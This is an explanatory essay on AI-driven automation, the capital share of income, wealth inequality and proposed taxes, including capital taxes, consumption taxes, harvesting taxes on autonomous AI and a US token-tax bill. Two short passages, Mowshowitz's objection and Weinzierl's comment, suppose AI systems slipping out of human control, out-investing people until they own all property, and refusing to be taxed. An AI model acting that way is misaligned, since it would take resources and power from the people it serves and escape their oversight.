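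Their title refers to *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), in which the French economist Thomas Piketty predicted that inequality would keep growing even without AI. Trammell and Patel think his prediction was wrong for the economies he studied but will probably hold for automated ones.

### Why Piketty was probably wrong about the past

Piketty observed that rich people save more of their income than poor people and earn higher returns, so their capital grows faster. But a few families could own most of the capital without making incomes very unequal, as long as capital earned only a small share of national income. Trammell and Patel point out that two firms grow most of America's carrots, and this adds very little to inequality. The effect on income inequality therefore depends on whether capital's share of income rises as capital accumulates.

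In Piketty's model, the ratio of capital to annual output settles at the saving rate divided by the growth rate. In Raval's example, people save 12% of income, so if growth falls from 3% to 1% a year, capital rises from 4 to 12 times annual output. Capital's share of income is this ratio multiplied by the return on capital, so when the ratio triples, the share rises only if the return falls by less than two-thirds. Piketty expected the return to fall by less than that. The standard view is that it would fall by more, because a third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands. On this view, more capital also makes each worker more valuable, so accumulation raises wages and corrects the inequality it causes.

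The evidence mostly favours the standard view. Capital's share in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40% for centuries, although the amount of capital has grown enormously. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Trammell and Patel also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy.

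Piketty relied on evidence from Britain and France, where capital was scarcer in the mid-20th century than before or since, yet its share of income dipped instead of rising. Rognlie (2014), in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, objected that Piketty's reasoning ignores changes in the price of capital. If house prices double, the statistics show more capital even though nobody has built anything. Rognlie (2016), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, then found that housing accounted for the entire rise in capital's share of income, after depreciation, in developed economies since 1948. Rising income for landlords is a source of inequality, but it doesn't show that machines are replacing workers.

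### Capital's share and the level of wages

Economists describe how easily machines replace workers by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms use σ% more capital per worker. The standard production function that keeps this number constant is

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is the weight of capital in production. If capital and labour each earn what their last unit adds to output, capital's share of income is

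aK^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ].

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and more capital lowers capital's share. When σ is above 1, more capital raises it.

Suppose K and L both start at 1 and capital's share starts at 30%, so a is 0.3. Capital then grows tenfold, while the number of workers and the technology stay the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and capital's share falls to 0.03/0.73, or about 4%. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½ and the share rises to 0.95/1.65, or about 58%. The table sets output before the change at 100, of which workers receive 70.

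| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Capital's share | Total wages | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 137 | 4% | 131 | +88% |
| 1 | 200 | 30% | 140 | +100% |
| 2 | 272 | 58% | 115 | +65% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 370 | 81% | 70 | 0% |

Workers do not necessarily get poorer when labour's share of output falls. At an elasticity of 2, labour's share drops from 70% to 42%, yet wages rise by 65% because workers receive a smaller part of a much larger output. Even with perfect substitution, wages stop rising but do not fall.

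Most estimates of the elasticity for today's economy are below 1, but Trammell and Patel expect advanced AI and robotics to push it above 1. They define full automation as a state in which machines are plentiful and can make every good, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, and in a January 2026 clarification Trammell and Patel allow that wages could be very high. But they expect wages to become a negligible part of total income.

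### What would make wages fall

Korinek and Juelfs argued that pay cannot exceed what a machine costs for the same job, so wages would fall as machines got cheaper. Trammell questions a common form of this argument in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025). If a kilowatt-hour of electricity can do a person's work, then it produces something valuable, and the owner of the power station can charge a lot for it. The ceiling on pay therefore need not fall, and wages drop only if some further condition holds.

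One possibility is that people and machines compete for limited land and minerals, so doubling the number of workers and robots might produce less than twice the output. In Trammell's example, output is Y = √(AK + BL), where A and B measure the productivity of capital (K) and labour (L), and robots are perfect substitutes for people. If capital at first supplies 30 of 100 units of input and then grows tenfold, the total rises to 370 and wages fall by 48%. Trammell thinks this effect is weak at present because only a small share of income goes to natural resources.

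He takes another possibility more seriously, which is that capital stops being used to help workers. Some capital works on its own, like a robot factory, and the rest serves as tools for people:

Y = A(1 − z)K + (zK)^α (BL)^(1−α)

Here z is the fraction of capital that firms use as tools, and α is the share of income that tools earn in the part of the economy where people work. Firms divide capital between tools and robot factories so that it earns the same return in both. When A rises, robot factories earn more, so firms shift capital into them and workers have fewer tools. If α is one-third, a fourfold rise in A halves the wage. But wages rise if tool technology improves as fast as robot technology. This gives some support to Acemoglu and Restrepo's wish to steer technology, although Trammell and Patel see no hope of keeping labour indispensable for ever that way.

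Wages can also diverge, because a worker whose skill robots only partly replace could earn more while a worker they replace perfectly gains nothing.

*Resolving the Automation Paradox*, by contrast, argues that a falling labour share will probably raise wages. It estimates that labour's share is currently above the wage-maximising level in all twelve industrialised countries it covers. The result assumes constant returns to scale (doubling workers and machines doubles output), which excludes the crowding in Trammell's first case. In the United States, labour's share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, but Haver Analytics sees no further AI-driven fall in data up to early 2026.

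### How fortunes grow apart

Trammell and Patel care more about inequality than about wages. They measure it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would be as unequal as wealth is now. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

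They expect the actual result to be worse, because people do not all hold the same mix of assets. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in housing, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to producing robots or energy. The richest 1% own 54% of household-held shares in listed companies, while the poorest half own 1%.

From there, small differences in growth compound. Suppose two people each own $1 million and reinvest everything, one at 8% a year and the other at 5%. After 50 years the first has $46.9 million and the second $11.5 million, so the gap is about fourfold:

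(1.08/1.05)^50 ≈ 4.1

The same gap opens if both earn 8% but one spends three-eighths of the income. Trammell and Patel think the rich will continue to earn higher returns and save a larger share of their income. They can spread the cost of good investment advice over more money and buy into private companies that ordinary savers cannot invest in. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

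Until now, old fortunes have been limited because heirs squandered them and newcomers built new ones from wages or by founding companies. Under full automation, newcomers would have little in wages to save, and AI would found companies for whoever owned it. A child's place in the wealth distribution would depend on how much her parents owned and how much of it they passed on. If they spent the family's capital, she could almost never earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to put their money in trusts that heirs cannot empty. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import machines and put underused labour to work with them.

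This part of the argument depends on differences in saving and returns that last for generations. The difference in returns is more doubtful. In a conversation with Patel in June 2026, Trammell pointed out that most American corporate wealth is still publicly traded, and he guessed that investing in the whole economy would become easier over time. But better access to shares would not help people who have nothing to invest, and about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth.

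### Why the tax would have to be global

Trammell and Patel propose Piketty's remedy, a tax on capital at rates that rise steeply with the size of the fortune. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily, because people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about their own future spending, so taxing inheritances would discourage saving less. The capital tax would have to apply worldwide, since investors could otherwise build their next robot factory in a country without the tax, and the factory would not need local workers.

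Trammell and Patel admit that taxing capital would do more economic damage than it does today. In an economy that grows by accumulating machines, less saving means permanently slower growth. If the tax reduced growth from 8% to 7% a year, output after 50 years would be 37% smaller. They accept this loss because the alternatives seem inadequate. A tax on land and minerals could raise at most what those resources earn, currently about 5% of world income. A minimum spending rule for the rich would work like a 100% tax on saving above a limit. The state could own all the capital and share out the proceeds, but then citizens would own none of it themselves.

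Critics raised another alternative, a tax on consumption. In a January 2026 addition to the essay, Trammell and Patel accepted that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would redistribute income without discouraging saving. But it would not stop ownership from becoming concentrated, which they fear would concentrate power too. Their phrase "essentially the only way" therefore applies only to inequality of wealth and pre-tax income, since a consumption tax would also reduce inequality in what people can spend.

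### Who would bear it

Tax incidence is the question of who ends up poorer because of a tax, regardless of who hands over the money. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that workers would bear much of a tax on capital. Savers want a certain return for postponing their spending. If a tax pushes the return below that level, they save less, capital becomes scarcer, and firms pay more for it. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall. Owners could not avoid a worldwide tax by moving their capital abroad, but they could still respond by spending more and saving less.

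If savers insist on exactly the same return after tax, and technology stays the same, the effect of a small tax on wages is

% fall in wages = [capital's share / labour's share] × % rise in the return firms must pay.

A 1% rise in the required return cuts wages by 0.43% when capital's share is 30%, and by 1.36% when it is 58%. Albrecht concludes that easy substitution of capital for labor, which drives the inequality in Trammell and Patel's account, also makes their tax worse for workers. The elasticity of substitution does not appear in the formula, so it affects wages indirectly. Easy substitution raises capital's share as machines accumulate. It also makes firms give up more capital when the price of capital rises, which leaves the government with less to tax.

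The economies in the table above show how much difference this makes. Suppose a government taxes capital income at 20% and gives all the revenue to workers. Ignoring depreciation, savers then need a pre-tax return a quarter higher than before.

| | Elasticity 0.5, before capital grows | Elasticity 2, after capital grows |
|---|---|---|
| Wages without the tax | 70 | 115 |
| Long-run change in capital | −15% | −60% |
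| Wages with the tax | 63 | 91 |
| Revenue paid to workers | 6 | 15 |
| Workers' income with the tax | 69 | 106 |

Workers get back nearly all of their loss in the first economy, but in the second they end up 8% poorer even though they receive all the revenue. Capital's share falls from 58% to 46%, so the tax still makes incomes more equal. Under partial automation, Albrecht's objection holds if the aim is to raise workers' incomes and savers respond as he assumes.

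That assumption is strong. Existing machines would remain when the tax arrived, so workers in the second economy would at first gain 31, and the loss would develop only as capital wore out. Savers below the tax threshold might also replace some of the capital that the rich no longer supplied. The richest may be less sensitive to returns than assumed. Patel suggested in the June conversation that some of them accumulate wealth for its own sake. Such people might keep investing after the tax, in which case they would bear more of the tax themselves.

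Under full automation, with capital a perfect substitute for labour, wages no longer depend on the amount of capital, so a tax on capital cannot lower them. The return before tax cannot rise to compensate owners, since technology alone determines it. As Trammell and Patel said, owners therefore bear the tax, and it slows growth. Albrecht does not really dispute this, since he defends the conventional case against capital taxes so long as AI has not fully displaced human labour, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Brian Albrecht Cited in The New York Times on AI Tax Proposals*.

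Albrecht does doubt that the economy will get that far. Short of perfect substitution, labour's share approaches zero only if capital keeps accumulating without limit, and for that its return must always exceed depreciation plus the return savers require. Fast progress raises depreciation by making machines obsolete quickly. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, the next machine must bring in 33% a year, however many machines already exist. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%. Trammell has since become less definite too. He told Patel in June that capital's share could rise or fall, because people might tire of machine-made goods and spend their money on human performers and carers. He still expects it to rise, since new kinds of machine-made goods keep appearing. But fortunes can diverge even at a capital share of 70%, so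 Albrecht's doubt weakens the prediction about labour's share more than the one about inequality.

A legislature cannot be sure which of these economies it is in. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration or Acceleration by Taxation*, calculate that a fixed tax on AI designed for a world in which AI replaces labour does great harm if AI instead makes labour more valuable, and vice versa. They propose a rule that taxes automation when real wages fall and subsidises it when they rise. Noah Smith's proposed profits tax would rise when labour's share fell. With an elasticity of 2, wages rise while labour's share falls, so Smith's rule would raise taxes on profits while Choi and Connell's would subsidise automation. The better rule depends on whether the aim is higher wages or less inequality, which no estimate of the elasticity can settle.

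### Whether people would still own the machines

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises. He objects to their unstated premises that people will survive, keep control of AI, remain the owners of capital and be able to enforce their property rights against systems far more capable than they are. If AI systems could own property, he expects they would end up with all of it, because they would invest better than people. He also doubts that inheritance taxes would raise much if medicine had abolished ageing.

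These objections are serious under full automation but have little force under partial automation, in which firms and armies still need people and courts still enforce ownership. Trammell and Patel answer that political power can come from the ability to destroy as well as the ability to produce. Ordinary people might keep enough destructive power to demand a say, and a state could design its institutions to preserve that. This is the weakest passage in the essay, because destructive power in many hands also gives a government reason to watch and disarm its citizens, and an automated army would make that easier.

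Mowshowitz also denies that inequality is a problem in itself. He does not mind if somebody else owns a galaxy, as long as everyone is rich and safe. In a very rich economy, a small tax could support everyone. If output were ten times today's, a tax of 10% would raise as much as the whole economy now produces. Output grows much less under partial automation. In the example with an elasticity of 2, it is less than three times its starting level, and a tax large enough to replace many people's wages would also reduce investment. Mowshowitz accepts one argument against inequality, which is that the rich can turn wealth into political power. This is also the main reason Trammell and Patel give for spreading ownership as well as income.

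The two sets of objections make timing a problem for their tax. If governments introduce it while most people still work, it may lower wages. If they wait for full automation, the owners of the machines may be too powerful to tax. To avoid this problem, Trammell suggested in the June conversation with Patel that the state raise money from a broad tax, such as one on consumption, buy shares with it and give them to everyone. A flat consumption tax does not reduce the return on saving, so Albrecht's objection would largely not apply, and people would own part of the capital before their wages lost importance. They would have to give up some spending now, and the shares would have to include the companies that eventually do well. The plan resembles Meade's more than Piketty's, because it gives people property early instead of taxing fortunes after they have formed.

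## Korinek and Lockwood's plan for taxes after wages

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) propose a plan for funding governments once wages shrink. It centres on a broad tax, such as one on consumption, which Trammell's idea of buying shares for everyone also relied on. Lee Lockwood is an economist at the University of Virginia. Anton Korinek, Juelfs's co-author, holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

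In *The future of tax policy* (2026), a shorter version for general readers, Korinek and Lockwood say that about three quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labour. They expect revenue from labour to shrink relative to the economy as AI takes over work, while people still consume most of what the economy produces. In a later stage, AI systems would also use most of the output, and taxes on human consumption would also fail to raise enough revenue.

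### What economists had concluded about wages and capital

A tax on earnings redistributes income but makes some people work less. Suppose an hour of work produces $50 and the worker values an hour of free time at $35. She works if there is no tax, but a 40% tax leaves her only $30, so she stays at home. This loses $15 of value, and the government collects nothing. The government could avoid this loss by taxing people on what they are able to earn, but it can observe only what they do earn. The best tax rate is therefore higher when earnings are more unequal and lower when people respond more strongly to the tax.

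In 1976 Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed that a government that already taxes earnings should not also tax some goods more heavily than others, as long as how much people work does not affect which goods they prefer. The same reasoning applies to saving, because a tax on the return to saving is a heavier tax on goods bought later. If savings earn 5% a year and the government takes 30% of the return, the tax reduces what a dollar saved can buy by 1.4% after one year and by 35% after thirty.

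Hemel (2024), in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, explains that such a tax discourages work as well as saving, because people work partly to pay for later consumption. A tax on earnings that raised the same money would discourage only work. Economists therefore often advised governments not to tax the normal return to capital, the return that investors need, allowing for risk, before they will invest.

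Stanley Fischer reached the opposite result in 1980 by asking which rate is best once people have already saved. A tax can no longer change how much they saved, so the best rate is 100%. Savers can foresee this, which makes a promise of a zero rate hard to believe. Hemel places real governments between the two cases, because large fortunes already exist and people are still deciding whether to save. A one-off levy would be ideal if everyone believed the government would never repeat it, but few governments can make that promise convincing. Japan carried out such a levy in 1946–47, with a top rate of 90%.

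Other economists dispute the zero rate itself. Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez recommended in 2011 that governments tax capital income without exempting the normal return. Korinek and Lockwood keep the traditional advice of a zero rate, but acknowledge that their proof requires people to be able to borrow freely and to have the same earning ability all their lives. Many households do not meet these conditions. A young worker who cannot borrow and has no savings, for example, gains nothing from a higher return on saving but still pays whatever tax replaces the one on capital.

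### Consumption taxes as wages shrink

Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on wages can raise. If α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly hours of work respond to after-tax pay, the maximum as a share of output is

R/Y = (1 − α) / [1 + ε(1 − α)].

With an ε of 0.5, the limit is 46% of output when capital's share is 40%, 18% when it is 80%, and 5% when it is 95%. American governments now collect about a quarter of GDP in tax. In a much larger economy, 18% of output could still exceed today's whole budget, but greater inequality would also strengthen the case for redistribution.

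The replacement would be a constant tax on consumption. It has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on the wealth that people already hold, both at the rate

τ / (1 + τ),

where τ is the consumption tax as a fraction of the pre-tax price. At 25%, someone with $100 can buy goods with a pre-tax price of $80, whether the $100 came from her wages or her grandfather's shares. The tax therefore works like a 20% charge on both. The rate is the same this year and thirty years from now, so saving carries no penalty. If wages vanish, only the charge on existing wealth remains. In the model, the government could then raise the rate without limit and share out the revenue until everyone consumed the same amount, and investment would not suffer.

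Outside the model, high rates encourage evasion and lead people to make at home what they would otherwise buy. A sales tax makes a dishwasher more expensive, for example, but does not apply to the time spent washing dishes by hand. Most economists recommend nearly uniform rates today because taxes do more harm by discouraging work than in these other ways. Once work matters less, Korinek and Lockwood think it would be worth varying the rates, for example by taxing digital services, which are easy to monitor, at higher rates than goods that people can sell on the black market. If consumption taxes still raised too little, they would accept some tax on the normal return to capital.

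American governments would have to take about 37.5% of consumption to raise all their current tax revenue from it. Many critics object that such taxes are regressive, since rich households spend a smaller share of their income. Suppose one household earns $40,000 and spends all of it, while another earns $1 million and spends $200,000. A 20% tax on spending takes $8,000 from the first household and $40,000 from the second, or 20% and 4% of their incomes. If the government then pays each household $24,000, the poorer one gains $16,000 overall and the richer one loses $16,000.

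The payment resolves the objection as far as living standards go, but the richer household has still saved $800,000 and pays no tax on that until somebody spends it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect almost all income eventually to come from computing hardware and robots. They conclude that inequality will fall permanently only if policy spreads the ownership of this capital or the income from it. They favour giving everyone either capital or a basic income funded by taxes on capital. Like Trammell and Patel, they care about who owns the machines as well as who can afford to consume.

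### Taxing rents and restoring competition

Korinek and Lockwood would tax rents heavily, because such a tax need not reduce output. In theory, a cash-flow tax can separate rents from the normal return. Suppose a company invests $100 and its owners need a 5% return. Under a 30% cash-flow tax, the company deducts the whole investment at once, so the government in effect contributes $30 and later takes 30% of the receipts. If the project brings in $105, the owners receive $73.50, still a 5% return on their $70, so they go ahead. If it brings in $150 because the company has a monopoly, the government receives $45 for its $30. That is $13.50 more than it would receive with a 5% return, or 30% of the $45 of rent.

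For this to work, the government must also bear 30% of the losses, which is hard to arrange. Rent is also hard to distinguish from a reward for risk. Suppose ten companies each invest $100 in AI, nine lose everything and one gets back $1,050. The winner seems to have earned a large rent, but the ten together made only 5%. A windfall tax that took the winner's profit without offsetting the others' losses would make further investment unattractive.

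Corporate income tax already falls partly on rents, because deductions for depreciation and interest exempt much of the normal return. Korinek and Lockwood also point to other sources of rent, such as land, radio spectrum, satellite orbital slots, rare earth deposits and datasets that nobody can reproduce. Most of these are easier to identify than the monopoly part of an AI company's profit.

Competition policy could prevent monopoly income from arising, so that there would be none to tax. Suppose an AI service costs $2 a unit to provide. Customers would buy eight units at a price of $2, and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. A monopolist would maximize its profit by charging $6, selling four units and making $16. Its customers would gain $8, the difference between what those units are worth to them and what they pay. A tax on nearly all of the profit would raise almost $16 but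 leave the price at $6, because that price would still maximize the company's after-tax profit. Competition would lower the price to $2 and give customers a gain of $32, compared with a total of $24 for customers, the company and the treasury under the monopoly.

The disadvantage of competition is that its benefits go to people who buy AI services, and the treasury receives nothing to pass on to anyone else. It also does nothing about rents on land. If training a leading model costs so much that one producer is cheaper than several, regulators might do better to cap the price.

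In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) model the whole economy with a monopoly supplier of AI. The monopolist restricts the supply of AI, which slows the fall in wages among the workers whom AI replaces but leaves the economy poorer. A price cap at the competitive level restores the lost output, and redistribution can make all workers better off than under the monopoly. If the government taxes only part of the profits, the monopolist still restricts supply. Early profits are also too small to compensate the workers who lose. In one example, they are large enough only when AI is about six times as productive as when firms first adopted it. In this model, competition policy is therefore worth having even if the government can tax some of the profits.

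### Robots, computing power and tokens

Korinek and Lockwood judge each proposed AI tax by whether it falls on final consumers or on the equipment and services that businesses use in production. Tokens, in the third row below, are the small units of text or data by which AI companies measure and bill for the use of a model.

| Tax on | What it amounts to | Korinek and Lockwood's advice |
|---|---|---|
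| Digital services sold to consumers | Consumption tax | Use as wages shrink |
| Robot services sold to consumers | Consumption tax | Use as wages shrink |
| Tokens | Consumption tax, if only final users pay | Use as wages shrink, with businesses exempt |
| Robots | Capital tax | Keep mainly for robots owned by autonomous AI |
| Computing power | Capital tax | Keep mainly for autonomous AI |

If a drug company had to pay a tax on the AI tokens it used for research, the tax would become part of the price of its drugs, and pharmacies might add sales tax on top. The company would also use less AI than was worthwhile. Korinek and Lockwood compare a tax on computing power to a tax on steel during the Industrial Revolution.

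There are two reasons to doubt this advice during the transition, when many people still live from wages and governments are most likely to be choosing among these taxes. Korinek and Stiglitz have argued that a tax on machines that replace workers can push inventors toward machines that help them, which can be worth some lost efficiency where redistribution is costly. And in the model of *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), a tax on AI becomes optimal once cognitive workers start to consider moving to manual jobs, which could happen soon.

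### Harvesting from machines that keep their output

In the later stage, nearly all capital belongs to autonomous AI systems or to a few owners who already consume all they want, and these holders invest most of the output in more machines. Korinek and Lockwood then reverse their advice and recommend taxing the capital itself. They treat setting the rate as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much to cut from a growing forest.

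Let K be the AI's capital. Over a year it grows to GK, after the AI has used what it wants for its own purposes. The government takes a fraction τ for people to consume, and the rest becomes next year's capital:

cₜ = τGKₜ and Kₜ₊₁ = (1 − τ)GKₜ.

People's wellbeing is the logarithm of their consumption, so each doubling adds the same amount. They give next year's wellbeing a weight of β, slightly below 1, compared with this year's. After t years, capital is K₀[(1 − τ)G]ᵗ, and therefore

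ln cₜ = ln τ + t ln(1 − τ) + terms that do not contain τ.

The government multiplies each year's wellbeing by βᵗ and adds up all the years. Since the sum of βᵗ is 1/(1 − β) and the sum of tβᵗ is β/(1 − β)², it maximises

ln τ / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)².

A higher τ increases consumption now but slows its growth. The two effects balance when

1/τ = β / [(1 − β)(1 − τ)], which gives τ = 1 − β.

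The best tax rate therefore equals the rate at which people discount the future. The table applies it to capital of 1,000 that grows by 20% a year before tax.

| | Discount rate of 4% (β = 0.96) | Discount rate of 1% (β = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rate | 4% | 1% |
| Consumption in the first year | 48 | 12 |
| Tax as a share of the year's growth | 24% | 6% |
| Yearly growth after tax | 15.2% | 18.8% |

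The more patient society starts out consuming a quarter as much as the other and overtakes it after about 45 years. The 4% tax applies to the whole stock of capital, so it resembles a wealth tax more than a tax on profits, and it takes almost a quarter of the year's gain.

The simple result depends on assuming logarithmic utility. The general formula is τ = 1 − β^σ G^(σ−1), where σ measures how willing people are to move consumption between years. Korinek and Lockwood consider values below 1 the most realistic. At a σ of 0.5, the best tax rates in the table become 11% and 9%. People will be much richer later, so even a patient society wants to consume more now, and the discount rate makes little difference.

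Corporate tax could be a starting point for taxing the AI, because it already applies to legal entities that are not human. Legislators would have to extend it to everything the AI accumulates, since an AI that reinvested its surplus might report little taxable profit.

### Whether taxes are the hard part

Mowshowitz doubted that people could enforce property rights against far more capable machines, and the economist Matthew Weinzierl has the same doubt about taxes. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, commented on an early draft for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. He asks why an AI outside human control would let people tax it, as the harvesting formula assumes it would.

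Weinzierl thinks the plan is close to existing practice if people stay in control. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax on consumption. Americans can deduct many kinds of saving from their taxable income, so for most households the income tax already resembles a consumption tax. Most countries also tax dividends, interest, capital gains and profits, whether or not optimal tax theory supports doing so. In the published version, Korinek and Lockwood thank Weinzierl and accept part of this, describing current tax systems as fairly well placed in some respects.

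Weinzierl worries more about displaced workers and political legitimacy. He thinks taxes on capital help people accept the economic system as fair, and that this benefit may far outweigh the investment those taxes discourage. Hemel adds that very low taxes on capital can also frighten investors, who may expect a backlash. Neither measures these effects, but if a government ignored them, voters or owners might soon overturn its taxes.

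Korinek and Lockwood would fund a basic income from consumption taxes, keeping to Korinek and Juelfs's view that payments should not normally depend on work. Weinzierl would rather use the same taxes to fund large work subsidies for displaced workers. The subsidised work could include tasks that are meaningful but unpaid today.

### Taxing the workers who gain

Long before wages disappear, some workers may gain from AI while others lose. In Jackson and Kanik's model, AI competes directly with workers such as routine coders and customer service staff, so their pay falls as AI gets cheaper. The engineers who build AI gain the most. Pay for a third group, which includes doctors and teachers, rises in line with the economy.

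The figures below apply the model's wage formulas to a simple case with equal numbers of replaceable workers and AI builders. Everyone earns 50 at first, and only the builders can produce AI. The last two columns show the tax on builders' wages that would keep the replaceable workers' incomes at 50 and the tax that would give everyone the same income.

| Productivity of AI | Wage of replaceable workers | Wage of AI builders | Tax to prevent a loss | Tax for equal incomes |
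|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 25% | 38% |
| 16 | 12.5 | 200 | 19% | 47% |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 9% | 50% |

The tax rate needed to prevent a loss rises at first and then falls, because the builders' wages eventually grow much faster than the gap the tax has to fill. A government that wants to share the gains equally must keep raising the rate. While AI is still spreading, the ratio between the two wages depends on AI's productivity and how firms produce it, not on the number of workers in each group. Retraining would therefore benefit the people who moved into the better-paid group without narrowing the gap for those who stayed behind.

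In the model, people work the same hours whatever the tax rate. It therefore leaves out cases like the woman who stayed at home because of a 40% tax, and understates the economic losses that the high rates in the last column would cause. The model also has no separate owners of capital. Jackson and Kanik note that if owners of hardware, energy or land receive part of the gains, the tax has to cover them as well.

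### Would growth pay the bills?

Governments might not need new taxes if AI made the economy grow fast enough. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) examine this possibility for the United States in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* In the official projection, federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% thirty years later. Dynan and colleagues compare this projection with four scenarios, which they present as illustrations, not forecasts.

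| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fewer people in work | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% of GDP |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 126% |
| Jobs go and new ones appear | 0.5 points | 2% of the labour force | The richest fifth | 126% |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% of the labour force | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 126% |

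In every scenario, debt ends up lower than in the official projection, by 39 points of GDP in the first and 49 in the others. Inequality helps the budget because the richest fifth pay a higher average tax rate. In the last scenario, the economy gains twice as much growth as in the two before it, but debt is no lower because all the extra income goes to capital. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would tax this income at about 15%, compared with 25.9% for the richest fifth's income overall. If labour and capital had shared the gains, debt would have been 94 points below the projection instead of 49, so the low tax on capital costs the budget 45 points of GDP.

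Even the 49 points may overstate the improvement. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy, and only 2 come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Pensions that people already receive rise with prices, for instance, so retirees would fall behind workers. Congress has kept revenue and most other spending roughly stable relative to GDP for decades. If it continued to do so, much of the improvement would disappear.

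Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, find the same problem in a model of the European Union, where governments tax labour more than capital and pay for most health care and education. In their main scenario, automation raises output by 12%. If public services grow as people get richer and want more of them, the deficit worsens by nearly 1% of output at unchanged tax rates. If governments freeze services at their present level, the deficit shrinks by 1.5%. Services could grow by 7.3% without worsening the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%.

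Dynan and colleagues list possible responses for each scenario. If inequality rises, they suggest more progressive taxes and wider public services. If jobs disappear, they suggest better unemployment insurance, wage insurance and training for sectors that are hiring. For the last scenario, they add public jobs in care, earlier retirement, a basic income, higher taxes on capital and public ownership of shares.

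Since nobody knows which scenario will come true, Korinek and Lockwood see advantages in starting some programmes on a small scale now, such as a modernised Trade Adjustment Assistance and modest purchases of shares through a public fund. Congress could also pass a law now that would have the fund start buying shares when capital's share of income passes a set level, which would cover the case that the Schatz and Wyden triggers miss. Waiting would be riskiest in the scenario where capital wins, because its owners might by then be able to block the purchases, as they might block Trammell and Patel's tax.

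## The bill to tax AI tokens and fund public jobs

Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses from any tax on AI tokens. A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), would instead tax AI companies on their sales to both businesses and consumers, and spend the money on public jobs. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 6 August as H.R. 10044. Three other Democrats have cosponsored it.

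### Who would pay, and how much

The tax would fall on companies that develop large AI models, sell access to them or modify them, with exceptions for some research and non-profit uses. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill by a service that tracks legislation, describes two yearly calculations. The company would owe whichever amount is larger:

- *Token amount:* the market value of the tokens its models process, multiplied by a token rate that starts at 2%.
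- *Transaction amount:* what customers pay for its AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies, multiplied by a transaction rate that starts at 3%.

Both rates rise with unemployment once it passes 5%. Suppose a company sells AI services for $10 billion, has $1 billion of taxable dealings with related companies, and processes tokens worth $12 billion, some of them for free users. The last column assumes, for illustration, that high unemployment has doubled both rates.

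| | Unemployment of 5% or less | Rates doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Token amount | $240 million | $480 million |
| Transaction amount | $330 million | $660 million |
| Tax owed | $330 million | $660 million |

If the company made a profit of $1 billion and could not raise its prices, the tax would take a third of that profit at first and two-thirds after the rates doubled. A company with no profit would also owe the tax. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI currently pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable.

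At the starting rates, the token amount is larger only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the taxable transactions. Casar told the New York Times that the second calculation is meant to stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token, according to TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*. The token amount could also matter for a company that gives AI away and earns its money from advertising, depending on which tokens count. PolicyRisk refers to tokens processed, but the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) refers to tokens sold, which would leave out free use.

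Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without buying tokens from its developer. A company that does this would pay the tax itself, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Tax officials would have to decide whether AI was responsible for a saving, and the investigators for Trade Adjustment Assistance often disagreed on that kind of question.

The tax rates depend on U-4, an unemployment measure that includes people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none. If the 30 people in the earlier example gave up looking for that reason, U-4 would rise to 8%, although the ordinary unemployment rate reached only 5.2%. U-4 would still not reflect a general fall in pay. It would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI, raising the tax on AI companies just as their customers were cutting back.
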